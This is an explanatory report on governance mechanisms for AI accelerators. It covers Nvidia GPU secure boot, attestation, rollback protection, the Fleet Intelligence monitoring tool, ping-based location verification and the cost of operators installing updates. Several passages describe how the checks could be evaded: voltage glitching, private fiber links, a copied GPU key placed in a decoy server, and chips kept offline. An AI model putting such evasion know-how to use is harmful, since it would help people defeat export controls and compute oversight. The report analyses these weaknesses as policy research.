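# Retrofitting AI chips already in data centers and building governance into new ones

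## What can be changed in an AI chip after it is sold

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. Most accelerators in service are graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures, though Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators. A leading model needs many thousands of these chips, very few companies can make them, and nobody can copy them like a file. Governments and researchers have therefore looked at using the chips to carry out rules on AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several candidates, including a chip that gives reliable evidence of its location and a chip that works only while it holds a valid license. Each is a governance mechanism, a function in or around a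 chip that reports, proves or limits how or where people use it.

Under a new rule, hardware that companies already own could only be retrofitted, meaning changed through software, firmware, or an added or replaced part. Hardware that is still being planned could get new silicon, meaning a changed physical design that a factory must manufacture. How far a retrofit can go depends on which parts of the product the maker left rewritable and who holds the keys to rewrite them.

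### An AI server from the inside out

The die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, is at the center of an AI chip. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it in the same package and hold the model's weights and intermediate results. The die also contains small general-purpose processors that manage the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites a figure of 10 to 40 of these processors on each Nvidia GPU.

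Three of these processors matter for security on the H100, a data-center GPU of Nvidia's Hopper generation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs their roles from patents, open driver code and intercepted traffic, because Nvidia documents little of this. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks firmware, the low-level code that runs on processors inside the device. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initializes the chip and manages its resources. SEC2 decrypts and verifies data that arrives from outside. Some of this is inference, and Nvidia's talks and patents are inconsistent about how tasks are divided between the FSP and SEC2.

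The GPU package sits on a board with memory that holds its start-up firmware (the VBIOS). On some products, the board also has a separate security chip that Nvidia calls an external root of trust. The boards are housed in a server with a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer with its own network connection that manages the machine independently of the main processors. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that technicians can use the BMC to control power, read temperatures and update the firmware of almost every component in the server.

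Network cards carry traffic between servers. A recent one, Nvidia's ConnectX-8, handles up to 800 gigabits a second, has programmable processors and encryption hardware, and can read the GPU's memory directly. A data processing unit (DPU) is a similar but more capable device that can inspect, encrypt and control a server's traffic. The host CPU is an ordinary server processor whose operating system controls the accelerator through software called the driver. A single rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, plus network cards and DPUs.

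Nearly every one of these layers mixes parts that the factory settles for good with code that somebody can replace later.

| Layer | Fixed at manufacture | Open to change after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Circuits, boot code in read-only memory, device key in fuses | Firmware of the on-die processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory circuits | Nothing significant in current products |
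| GPU board | Wiring and soldered chips | VBIOS, firmware of the external root of trust and of the switches between GPUs |
| BMC | Its processor | Its firmware; on plug-in designs, the whole module |
| Network card or DPU | Its circuits | Its firmware, a DPU's operating system, or the whole card |
| Host | CPU circuits | Operating system, driver and system firmware |

Fuses are a partial exception to the middle column. Each fuse is a tiny switch storing one bit, which software can burn from 0 to 1 but never change back. The manufacturer burns some fuses at the factory, including those that hold the device's secret key, and can leave others blank for later use.

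A complete right-hand column would be longer. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* gives separate version numbers for at least seven kinds of component on the GPU tray alone, and it also covers drives and network adapters. Several companies make these parts, and each has a say in what code its parts accept.

### An update on its way from the manufacturer to a running GPU

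An H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. If Nvidia writes an update that makes the chip report one extra fact about itself, it first computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. It then signs the hash with a private key that only Nvidia holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only Nvidia can produce one. A government or a university could therefore write excellent governance firmware for the H100 but couldn't run it unless Nvidia signed it.

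According to Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*, the data-center operator then downloads the package from a support portal and sends it to the machine through the BMC or from the host's command line. Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* gives the sequence for its DGX servers. The operator first stops all GPU activity, since even a routine status query can block the update. The operator then updates the BMC, which restarts, followed by the motherboard tray and then the GPU tray, where the VBIOS, the GPU switches and the external roots of trust update in parallel. Finally, the operator cuts and restores power to the whole system and checks the version numbers. An ordinary restart is not enough for some parts, including the external root of trust, which load new code only after the power supplies have lost current.

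The GSP's firmware instead comes bundled with the driver, which loads it onto the GPU during start-up, as Gu and colleagues observed. A driver update alone can therefore change the code that runs on the die, and an operator who keeps an old driver also keeps the old GSP firmware.

When power returns, secure boot begins. This is a start-up check that lets a device run only firmware signed with an approved key. On the H100 it works as a relay:

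1. The FSP starts from boot code in read-only memory. That code checks the signature on the FSP's own firmware, and the external root of trust, if the board has one, checks it too.
2. The driver places a small first-stage program for the GSP in ordinary system memory and sends the FSP its address, hashes, public keys and signature. The FSP copies the program and verifies it before letting it run.
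3. The first-stage program loads the main GSP firmware into the GPU's memory and verifies that in turn.
4. The GSP starts SEC2. Gu and colleagues take this last step from a post by an Nvidia engineer, because the handover happens inside the chip where they could not watch it.

Nertney and Mandakolathur add that once the firmware has loaded, hardware blocks any modification until the next reset.

Each boot stage verifies the next, starting from the root of trust, a small block of hardware and fixed code that no earlier stage verifies. Every other security claim depends on the keys and checks in this block. Because the boot code is permanent, an attacker cannot overwrite it remotely, but Nvidia also cannot repair it if it turns out to have a flaw.

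Signature checks alone do not stop an operator from reinstalling old firmware, as Nvidia notes in documentation for its automotive chips. Last year's firmware may have a security hole or lack a new reporting function, but its signature is still valid. Rollback protection addresses this by storing a minimum version number and having the device reject any firmware older than that. Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* describes one method, for the company's small Jetson computers, in which the device compares a version number in the software with one recorded in a row of fuses. If the fuses record 5, version 4 will not start, even with a valid signature. A burned fuse cannot be restored, so the minimum can be raised but not lowered.

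Less is publicly documented about data-center GPUs. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that customers who use its security features with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier, at least not with Nvidia's support. It does not explain what enforces the limit. Nvidia's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* describes a similar limit for the network card. Rollback protection does not stop an operator from staying on old firmware, because the minimum version allowed on a machine does not rise if the new version is never installed.

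Attestation lets someone verify that an updated H100 is running the new firmware. The chip produces a signed statement of its identity, firmware and settings. Nvidia burns a unique secret into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. At start-up, the chip combines that secret with measurements of the firmware it has just loaded to derive the key that signs the statement. The signature is therefore tied to both the physical chip and the code on it.

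A verifier, which is a program outside the GPU, then checks the report. It follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root so that a tampered driver cannot substitute a false one. It uses an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Then it compares the report's measurements, of which there can be up to 64, with the reference values Nvidia publishes for that driver and VBIOS version. If any measurement does not match, the verifier treats the GPU as not being in the expected state.

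Today, most requests for proof that a chip is a genuine H100 with approved firmware come from cloud customers who want confidential computing, the hardware isolation and encryption that keep a workload hidden from the machine's operator. A regulator could request the same proof, but the proof would not show what the H100 is computing.

All of this assumes that the attacker works through software, but an owner with a laboratory can also attack the hardware. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which someone replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's power supply just as the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Designers have defenses, such as repeating the check, but Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's confidential computing does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024),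 the Washington think tank CNAS says that Nvidia's latest data-center GPUs have firmware verification and rollback protection, but considers both unlikely to stop someone with physical access. That may be tolerable for a cloud customer, since the cloud company guards the building, but it is a much bigger problem when the rule is meant to bind the building's owner.

### Four ways to deliver a mechanism

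In a study for ARIA, a British government research agency, Petrie and Aarne sort possible changes to accelerators into four routes. The routes differ mainly in whose help they need and whose security they rely on.

Software on the host CPU requires the least help from Nvidia, since a third party can write it and the operator installs it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitoring software is also of this type. By itself, such software is only as trustworthy as the operator, who controls the machine it runs on. It becomes more trustworthy if the CPU and GPU sign a record of the code they loaded, because such a record is hard to fake. But a developer can still choose not to run the monitored software. Petrie and Aarne conclude that this approach can verify how someone used a chip but cannot prevent a forbidden use.

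Firmware can go further, because the chip won't run without firmware it accepts. Secure boot protects the firmware, as does rollback protection on devices that have it, and its signals stay on the die, where they are hard to tamper with. But changing the firmware requires the cooperation of whoever holds the signing key. That is normally the chip's designer, though the maker of a network card or a BMC could act alone on its own component. Outsiders also have trouble auditing the firmware because the chip is proprietary.

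Adding or replacing hardware depends less on the accelerator's designer and more on the operator, because someone has to open the server. The new part might be a guarantee processor, a separate, auditable processor that observes an accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules. It could replace an existing network card or management module, or sit in a spare slot. It has its own root of trust, which helps if nobody trusts the one in the GPU. Its weakness is its connection to the accelerator, because an attacker may feed it false readings or unplug it. Petrie and Aarne therefore pair it with an enclosure that reveals or reacts to tampering.

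The last route, integrated hardware, puts the mechanism on the accelerator's board or in the die. On the die, the mechanism can monitor the workload most closely and its signals are hardest to intercept. The factory makes it together with the chip, so nobody can divert chips before it is added. This route also requires the most from the designer, who must open up proprietary plans and repeat the work for each type of accelerator. Very deep integration also makes it hard for outside auditors to examine the mechanism separately from the chip.

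Retrofits can be deployed sooner than new chips and can reach chips already in use, but a retrofit that relies on software or firmware can be no more secure than the root of trust built into those chips at the factory. Adding a separate hardware part partly avoids this limit, but the part is easier to remove than a mechanism built into the chip. Mechanisms built into new chips can be stronger than any retrofit, but they don't affect the chips people already own.

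### How to compare the routes

O'Gara and colleagues say that cost, operational impact and lead time matter for every mechanism they discuss. Five measures make these considerations specific enough to apply to each case.

Engineering effort is the skilled labor needed to design, build and test a mechanism, measured in person-years where an estimate exists. For example, Petrie and Aarne allow about 20 person-years for one component of their proposal, a language for describing AI workloads together with a system that checks the descriptions.

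Performance overhead is the speed an accelerator loses on a given workload when the mechanism is on. An overhead figure has to be reported with its workload because the loss can vary widely. For example, encrypting traffic between chips may badly slow a job that communicates constantly but barely affect one that seldom does.

Added cost per unit is the cost of the extra parts, power and cooling for each accelerator. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate an increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 percent with high-level political or corporate backing. For a $10 billion data center, a 1 percent increase is $100 million.

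Time to first deployment is the time from the start of serious work until the mechanism first operates in a customer's machine. A laboratory demonstration does not count as deployment.

Time to a meaningful share of the installed base is measured from the same start until the mechanism covers enough of all accelerators in service, counted by computing power because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. For software and firmware, this time depends on how quickly operators install an update. For new silicon, Petrie and Aarne add the years needed to design and manufacture the chip to the years until newer chips displace the older ones from frontier AI development. How much coverage is enough depends on the rule. A limit on the largest training runs could start to take effect once the newest clusters have the mechanism, but a scheme to trace smuggled chips misses every older chip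 that lacks it.

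## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and location checks by software

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia monitoring software that runs on the host CPU, collects readings from GPUs, and sends them to an Nvidia online service. It started as a maintenance tool, and within a year Nvidia was presenting it as a defense against chip smuggling.

### From an optional dashboard to a requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. Its dashboard would show them which of their GPUs were overheating, drawing too much power or starting to fail. Nvidia stressed that the software could read but not change a GPU's state, and that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The readings could still reveal a chip's approximate location. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review,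 Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether this could prevent smuggling.

Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence generally in May 2026, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The service is free, and cloud companies including Lambda and IREN had tried it before the release. Customers could choose whether to install it, though Nvidia had commercial ways to encourage them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covers a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

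On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Nvidia described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

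Nvidia made the announcement a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that its most advanced chips had reached China. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that the new policy departed from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Sellers have their own reason to adopt the software. An executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that export rules had become "another hurdle", and that his firm would install Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

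The requirement leaves out American cloud companies and firms that buy GPUs for their own use, and it takes effect only once the chips have reached a neocloud. In an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. A server that disappears at the second sale, for example, never runs Fleet Intelligence.

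The 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence monitors are also at most a few percent of the millions of data-center GPUs Nvidia has sold. Nvidia's own cloud service runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, roughly four times as many as Fleet Intelligence monitors worldwide.

### What the software checks

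Nvidia's post on the general release gives enough detail to follow a check from start to finish:

1. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each GPU server and enrolls the server in a "compute zone", a group of machines at the same physical or cloud location.
2. The agent reads data about the host, the GPUs, the links between them and the network, and sends it to Nvidia's service. Its source code is public, so an operator can see what leaves the building.
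3. The agent asks the GPU for a signed attestation report.
4. The agent forwards the report to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares it with the reference values.
5. The service returns a pass or a fail, and the result appears on the operator's dashboard. The check runs daily or on demand, and the operator can download the results as a report.

A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and runs the firmware Nvidia expects. It does not show where the GPU is, because a signed message looks the same whether it was sent from Johor or Shenzhen. The only location in Nvidia's technical post is the compute zone, which the operator chooses at enrollment. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communications latency, the time messages take to travel, to assess whether chips are at authorized sites. Nvidia's announcements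 and technical post describe no such measurement, and without one an auditor has to rely on the location the operator gives.

The agent also cannot control the GPU. If an operator deletes the agent, the GPU keeps working but disappears from the dashboard. An auditor can tell that it is missing only if someone has a list of the GPUs that should be reporting.

Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The operator of an H100, a Hopper chip, sees its temperature and errors but gets no signed proof that the readings come from a real H100. Nvidia does not list Ampere, the generation before Hopper, as supported.

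Nvidia does not explain why it left Hopper out. Hopper probably doesn't lack the necessary hardware, since the H100 already signs attestation reports for confidential computing. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also mentions a demonstration of location checks on H100s. Nvidia might therefore be able to add Hopper with new software. Until it does, many of the most relevant chips will not be covered, because Hopper was the company's leading generation for most of 2024 and probably accounted for many of the GPUs smuggled that year.

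Fleet Intelligence was a quick and cheap retrofit. Nvidia took about five months to go from announcement to general release, and about a year to reach 100,000 GPUs. It built the agent largely from monitoring and attestation tools it already had. Customers pay nothing and replace no parts. Nvidia says the agent has a low footprint but doesn't say how much it slows a GPU.

### Measuring distance by the delay of a reply

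Ping-based location verification checks where a chip is without relying on the operator's word. Trusted computers in known places, called landmarks, send a message to the chip and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark.

The standard treatment is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They first consider the obvious alternative, GPS, which can be accurate to a few meters, but its signals rarely reach a chip inside a data center, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. Checks based on a chip's internet address or nearby wifi networks are about as easy to defeat.

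Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance D in kilometers is

D = 200 × T

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the chip after 20 ms. The message traveled out and back, so the one-way time is at most 10 ms and the chip is at most 2,000 km away. A circle of that radius around Singapore just reaches the southern tip of China's Hainan island. A reply after 5 ms would shrink the radius to 500 km and rule out China.

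Location checks near a border need much faster replies. Brass and Aarne give the example of Seoul and the Chinese port of Qingdao, about 600 km apart. A landmark in Seoul could rule out Qingdao only if the reply came back in under 6 ms. For Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 km apart, the limit falls to 1 ms.

The method is useful against smugglers because they can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive early, so they can't make the chip seem closer than it is. An operator who adds a delay, or routes the traffic through a VPN, enlarges the circle where the chip could be and so fails to prove that it is nearby. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where its owner says than at finding a missing one.

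An undated, unsigned implementation outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes a procedure for doing this. The chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark, which passes the chip's address to other landmarks near its claimed location. Each of these sends about 20 pings and keeps the fastest result, since the slower ones mostly reflect network congestion. The system then finds the region where all the circles overlap. It repeats the measurement over hours or days before flagging a chip, because a single bad reading might only mean that a cable was down.

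A GPU cannot run this exchange alone, so the host CPU has to carry its messages. The outline requires the CPU to relay only what the GPU has signed and never sign anything itself. Otherwise, a CPU in Malaysia could answer on behalf of a GPU in China. Each millisecond the GPU spends signing adds 100 km to the circle's radius.

Fleet Intelligence already has a program on the host and, on the newer chips, a signature that only the GPU can make. To check location this way, it would also need a network of landmarks and a way to time that signature. According to the outline, the chip's designer would need to build the protocol into firmware, and data-center operators would need to open their firewalls to the pings.

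### How accurate it is, and how to cheat it

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. Brass and Aarne traced a packet from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm twice and traveled 11,050 km, though the cities are 7,500 km apart. Detours like this make chips look farther away than they are.

Estimates of the accuracy of delay-based methods range from 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the number of nearby landmarks. The outline cites a test in Europe that located machines to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and a test in the United States that did about as well with 450. Voltgrid News attributes a best case of about 20 miles (32 km) to CSET. Any of these would be accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to show which building a chip is in. If a data center were close to a restricted border, it would be hard to tell which side it was on.

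Accuracy and security also conflict. The safest rule assumes that signals travel at the fastest speed physics allows, 300 km per millisecond, because a satellite or radio link could be faster than fiber. But under that rule, the 20 ms reply from Singapore only proves that the chip is within 3,000 km, and the check fails to confirm the location of many chips that are nearby, because ordinary internet traffic is much slower. Brass and Aarne tested the rule with real ping times and estimated that such failures might happen in more than half of cases.

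The outline instead has its landmarks ping one another to measure how fast traffic moves in their region, and sets the limits accordingly. That gives tighter circles, but it lets a cheat exploit an unusually good connection. Suppose ordinary traffic in some region covers 100 km per millisecond. A 20 ms round trip would then imply that the chip is within 1,000 km. A smuggler with a private, direct fiber line could be 1,900 km away and still answer in time. This would take money and skill. A government might try it, but Brass and Aarne expect that most smugglers would not.

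Someone could also extract a GPU's secret key and put it in an ordinary server in an approved country. That server would pass every check while the GPU ran elsewhere. In 2026, researchers proposed GPU fingerprinting, which would identify a chip by its physical peculiarities as well as its stored key, so a copied key would not be enough. The test behind the proposal was small, and it is too early to know whether the method can distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

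Most evasion would not require any of this. A GPU that is switched off cannot answer a ping, so IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when many of them could change hands. A smuggler can also keep a GPU offline permanently and accept the risk that its failure to respond may start an investigation. And if a Chinese company rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, the chips pass the check without any deception because they are where they should be.

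### What it would cost

Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Other budgets are far higher. If each landmark costs about $25,000 a year, a network of 100 to 500 would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $10 million to $50 million over four years.

The gap comes mostly from the number and price of landmarks. At $25,000 each per year, $1 million pays for ten landmarks for four years. At $2,500, which is closer to the rent of an ordinary server, it pays for a hundred. The low figure is therefore possible only with very few landmarks or very cheap ones. Ten seems too few for a worldwide system when the European test used 80 and the American one 450. Cheap ones are more plausible, since the outline proposes renting servers from existing cloud providers. But landmarks used to decide whether a company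 has broken the law need better security and more upkeep than an ordinary rented server, so the millions-a-year range looks like the safer guess.

The top of that range, $12.5 million a year, is about 0.1 percent of the price of one $10 billion data center, and the landmarks would serve all data centers at once. Neither budget includes Nvidia's engineering, the operators' time, or the investigators who would have to follow up each suspicious reading, and those may well be the larger expense.

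Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the most thorough assessment so far, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. They conclude that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They judged each method by whether its results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. GPS, video inspections, mailing chips in for inspection, and inventory management tools fell short on security.

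That last category is awkward for Nvidia. As Nvidia's post documents it, Fleet Intelligence is an inventory tool with attestation for the newer chips. Attestation makes a GPU's identity hard to fake, but the operator still supplies the location. If Nvidia does time the replies, as EconoTimes reports, the tool is closer to the method CSET prefers. How close would depend on where the landmarks are and how well Nvidia has tested them.

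The CSET researchers also compared pings with inspections in a simulation of more than 10 million scenarios. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is good evidence about which method to choose, but weaker evidence that either is worth the money, because that depends on how many smugglers the checks would deter, which Feldgoise says can't be known exactly. CSET expects pings to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but inspectors would still have to visit the suspicious sites.

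CSET therefore recommends that BIS at first let each company choose its own method, and decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. It also recommends that a single body know where every chip is supposed to be, even after the chip has changed hands several times. Somebody would then notice a missing GPU if its Fleet Intelligence agent stopped reporting. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET wants a BIS-certified third party to run the landmarks, whereas Nvidia both sells the GPUs and runs the service that checks them.

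### Whether Nvidia could do it

The debate over whether location verification is feasible developed around the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require it for exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." He also said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. The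 claim therefore depends on the memory of one politician who wants the bill to pass. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also supports the bill, writes that Nvidia agrees it can implement location verification in software.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* offers better evidence than a private conversation, because it reports Nvidia's own statement that its GPUs can already gather the necessary data. The demonstration on H100s suggests that even a chip from 2022 can be used for location checks. Since November 30, Nvidia has also been committed to requiring location reports from some of its customers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are infeasible. The industry association's other claim, that the checks are "untested", is better supported. The accuracy tests in the outline located ordinary internet machines whose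 owners had no reason to cheat, and nobody has published a trial on a large number of GPUs whose owners had a reason to.

Some critics call tracking infeasible for a different reason. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) argues that it cannot work at scale, partly because a location is not very informative without context. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers there, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would show the same location in both cases, and better timing would not change that. This is a fair objection to relying on location alone. It is a weaker objection to the narrower aim of catching chips that have physically left the country they were sold to. The cheap version of the technology probably works well enough for that to be worth trying.

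## Getting operators to install and keep an update

A software or firmware retrofit depends on the data-center operator to install it. A governance update takes the operator's time and offers no benefit in return. The GPUs run no faster, and they now report on their owner or limit what the owner can do with them. Nvidia got around this lack of incentive by making Fleet Intelligence, which was once optional, mandatory for some customers.

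There seems to be no public record of how data centers respond to firmware whose only purpose is to enforce a rule on AI. The closest evidence comes from ordinary maintenance, where updates normally benefit the operator. Operators who are slow to install those updates will probably be slower to install ones they don't want.

### How Meta updates its fleet

Meta (2024) describes how it maintains its AI clusters, which it planned at the time to expand to 600,000 GPUs. Its engineers update more than 50 different components using what they call maintenance trains. They take a small group of servers out of service, apply every waiting upgrade, return the group to work and move on to the next. Meta guarantees that every server is reached within a certain period, but does not say how long that is.

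Servers in the same cluster therefore run different versions for a while. Meta accepts this for lower-level components, which often take hours to install or need a reboot, but keeps the software inside each training job identical on every machine. It installs a new version on a few servers before the rest, and an automatic system withdraws upgrades that fail. That system would also withdraw a governance update that crashed servers, even if the law required the update.

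Training does not have to stop for weeks to install an update. *TrainMover* (2024), a proposal for making training jobs resilient to interruptions, lists driver and firmware updates among the routine causes of interrupted training and notes that new custom hardware needs them often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 model. Of these, 47 were planned, for reasons such as firmware upgrades and configuration changes. The job still spent more than 90 percent of its time training.

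Meta could install a governance update across its fleet if it wanted to. Smaller operators have fewer engineers, but their task is simpler because they can often upgrade a whole cluster in one maintenance window.

### What the lost time costs

Ofir Israel of the security company Check Point said in Axios' *Generative AI puts GPU security in the spotlight* that customers pay so much for GPUs that they can't afford to take them offline for an update. He added that even a 2 percent loss is expensive.

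If N GPUs are offline for t minutes, the operator loses N × t / 60 GPU-hours. For 100,000 GPUs and 10 minutes, that is about 16,700 GPU-hours, or $33,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Ten minutes is realistic for restarting one very large job, since *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports restarts of up to 10 minutes at that scale. The GPUs in a training job usually work in step, so when one server goes offline, the whole job stops.

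A firmware update takes longer than a restart. Suppose the update keeps each server out of service for two hours, and each restart stops the whole job for 10 minutes. An operator who updates all 100,000 GPUs at once loses about 217,000 GPU-hours, 200,000 to the update and the rest to one restart. Updating in 50 groups of 2,000 loses more than a million GPU-hours if the job has to restart each time a group leaves, because the restarts alone add up to 833,000. Meta considers both idle capacity and interrupted jobs when it decides how many servers to take down together.

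Operators can avoid most of the extra restarts by timing updates to restarts that would happen anyway. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, does this with its training software. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), non-urgent changes wait until the next failure interrupts the job or a time limit, such as 24 hours, runs out. That system changes only the training software, but the same timing could work for firmware. Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate on 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. An operator with 2,000 spare GPUs could update those, swap them into the job at the next restart, and then update the 2,000 that came out. Fifty rounds would update all 100,000 GPUs in less than five days.

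The loss would then be close to the basic 200,000 GPU-hours, or $400,000. That is a substantial sum, but a fleet of this size has 876 million GPU-hours in a year, so one such update would use about 0.02 percent of them. Israel's 2 percent would be roughly 90 times as much. The lost time justifies scheduling an update carefully, but it is a poor reason to refuse one.

### Why operators keep old versions

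The bigger worry is that a new version will break something. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model on 2,048 GPUs of a Swiss supercomputer. Early runs were unstable and restarted often, partly because of slow storage and a problem in Nvidia's driver. The engineers also traced crashes to a defect in an Nvidia library that came with one software release. After such problems, a team has good reason to keep the last combination of versions that worked. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that by the time of the next model, a new driver went to a small test partition before it reached the rest of the cluster.

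Salpekar and colleagues found that a firmware bug had stopped some storage drives from writing data during a job on 32,000 GPUs. A bug like this gives operators a reason to install the next version quickly, but also a reason to distrust it.

Testing an update takes time because frameworks, drivers and libraries depend on one another. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of operations on 504 GPUs, lists the variety of combinations in use among the main difficulties of running AI clusters, because it makes results harder to reproduce. If a GPU's governance code were part of its GSP firmware, which comes bundled with Nvidia's driver, the operator would probably have to install a new driver too and test everything that relies on it.

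Isolated networks add another delay. Some operators keep clusters off the internet for security, so staff have to bring updates in by a separate route. Cloudflare, which runs data centers around the world, makes its server-management networks reachable only from inside each site. Isolation also makes a security patch feel less urgent, because the flaw is harder for attackers to reach.

All of these are honest reasons to wait, but a regulator can't tell from outside whether an operator is still testing a governance update or doesn't intend to install it.

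### A security flaw that took months to fix

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in firmware for BMCs, the small computers that manage servers. The flaw let an attacker bypass the login remotely and received the maximum severity score of 10. American Megatrends (AMI) made the firmware, and SecurityWeek reported that AMI's BMC software is in millions of devices from companies including Dell, Lenovo and Nvidia. At that point Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw in servers from four makers, not including Nvidia.

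AMI released its fix on March 11, but operators could not install it until their server makers had built it into firmware for their own models.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since AMI's fix |
|---|---|---|
| March 20 | HPE has a patch for one GPU server | 9 |
| April 17 | Lenovo releases its patch | 37 |
| April 25 | Gigabyte publishes its list of patched versions | 45 |
| June 25 | US government lists the flaw as exploited by attackers | 106 |
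| July 16 | US deadline for fixing it | 127 |

The HPE date comes from BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software*, which warns that the update needs downtime and testing. Lenovo's date comes from Network World, as quoted in itwbennett's *Vendors Slowly Patch Critical MegaRAC Flaw*. Gigabyte's date is the date of its own notice, *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025). The deadline comes from the entry *CVE-2024-54085* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

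The number of operators who had installed the fix by then is unknown. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* counted 4,110 devices on the public internet that appeared to run AMI's firmware, but Censys could not reliably tell which version each one had. An outsider cannot measure the share left unpatched without a signed report from each device.

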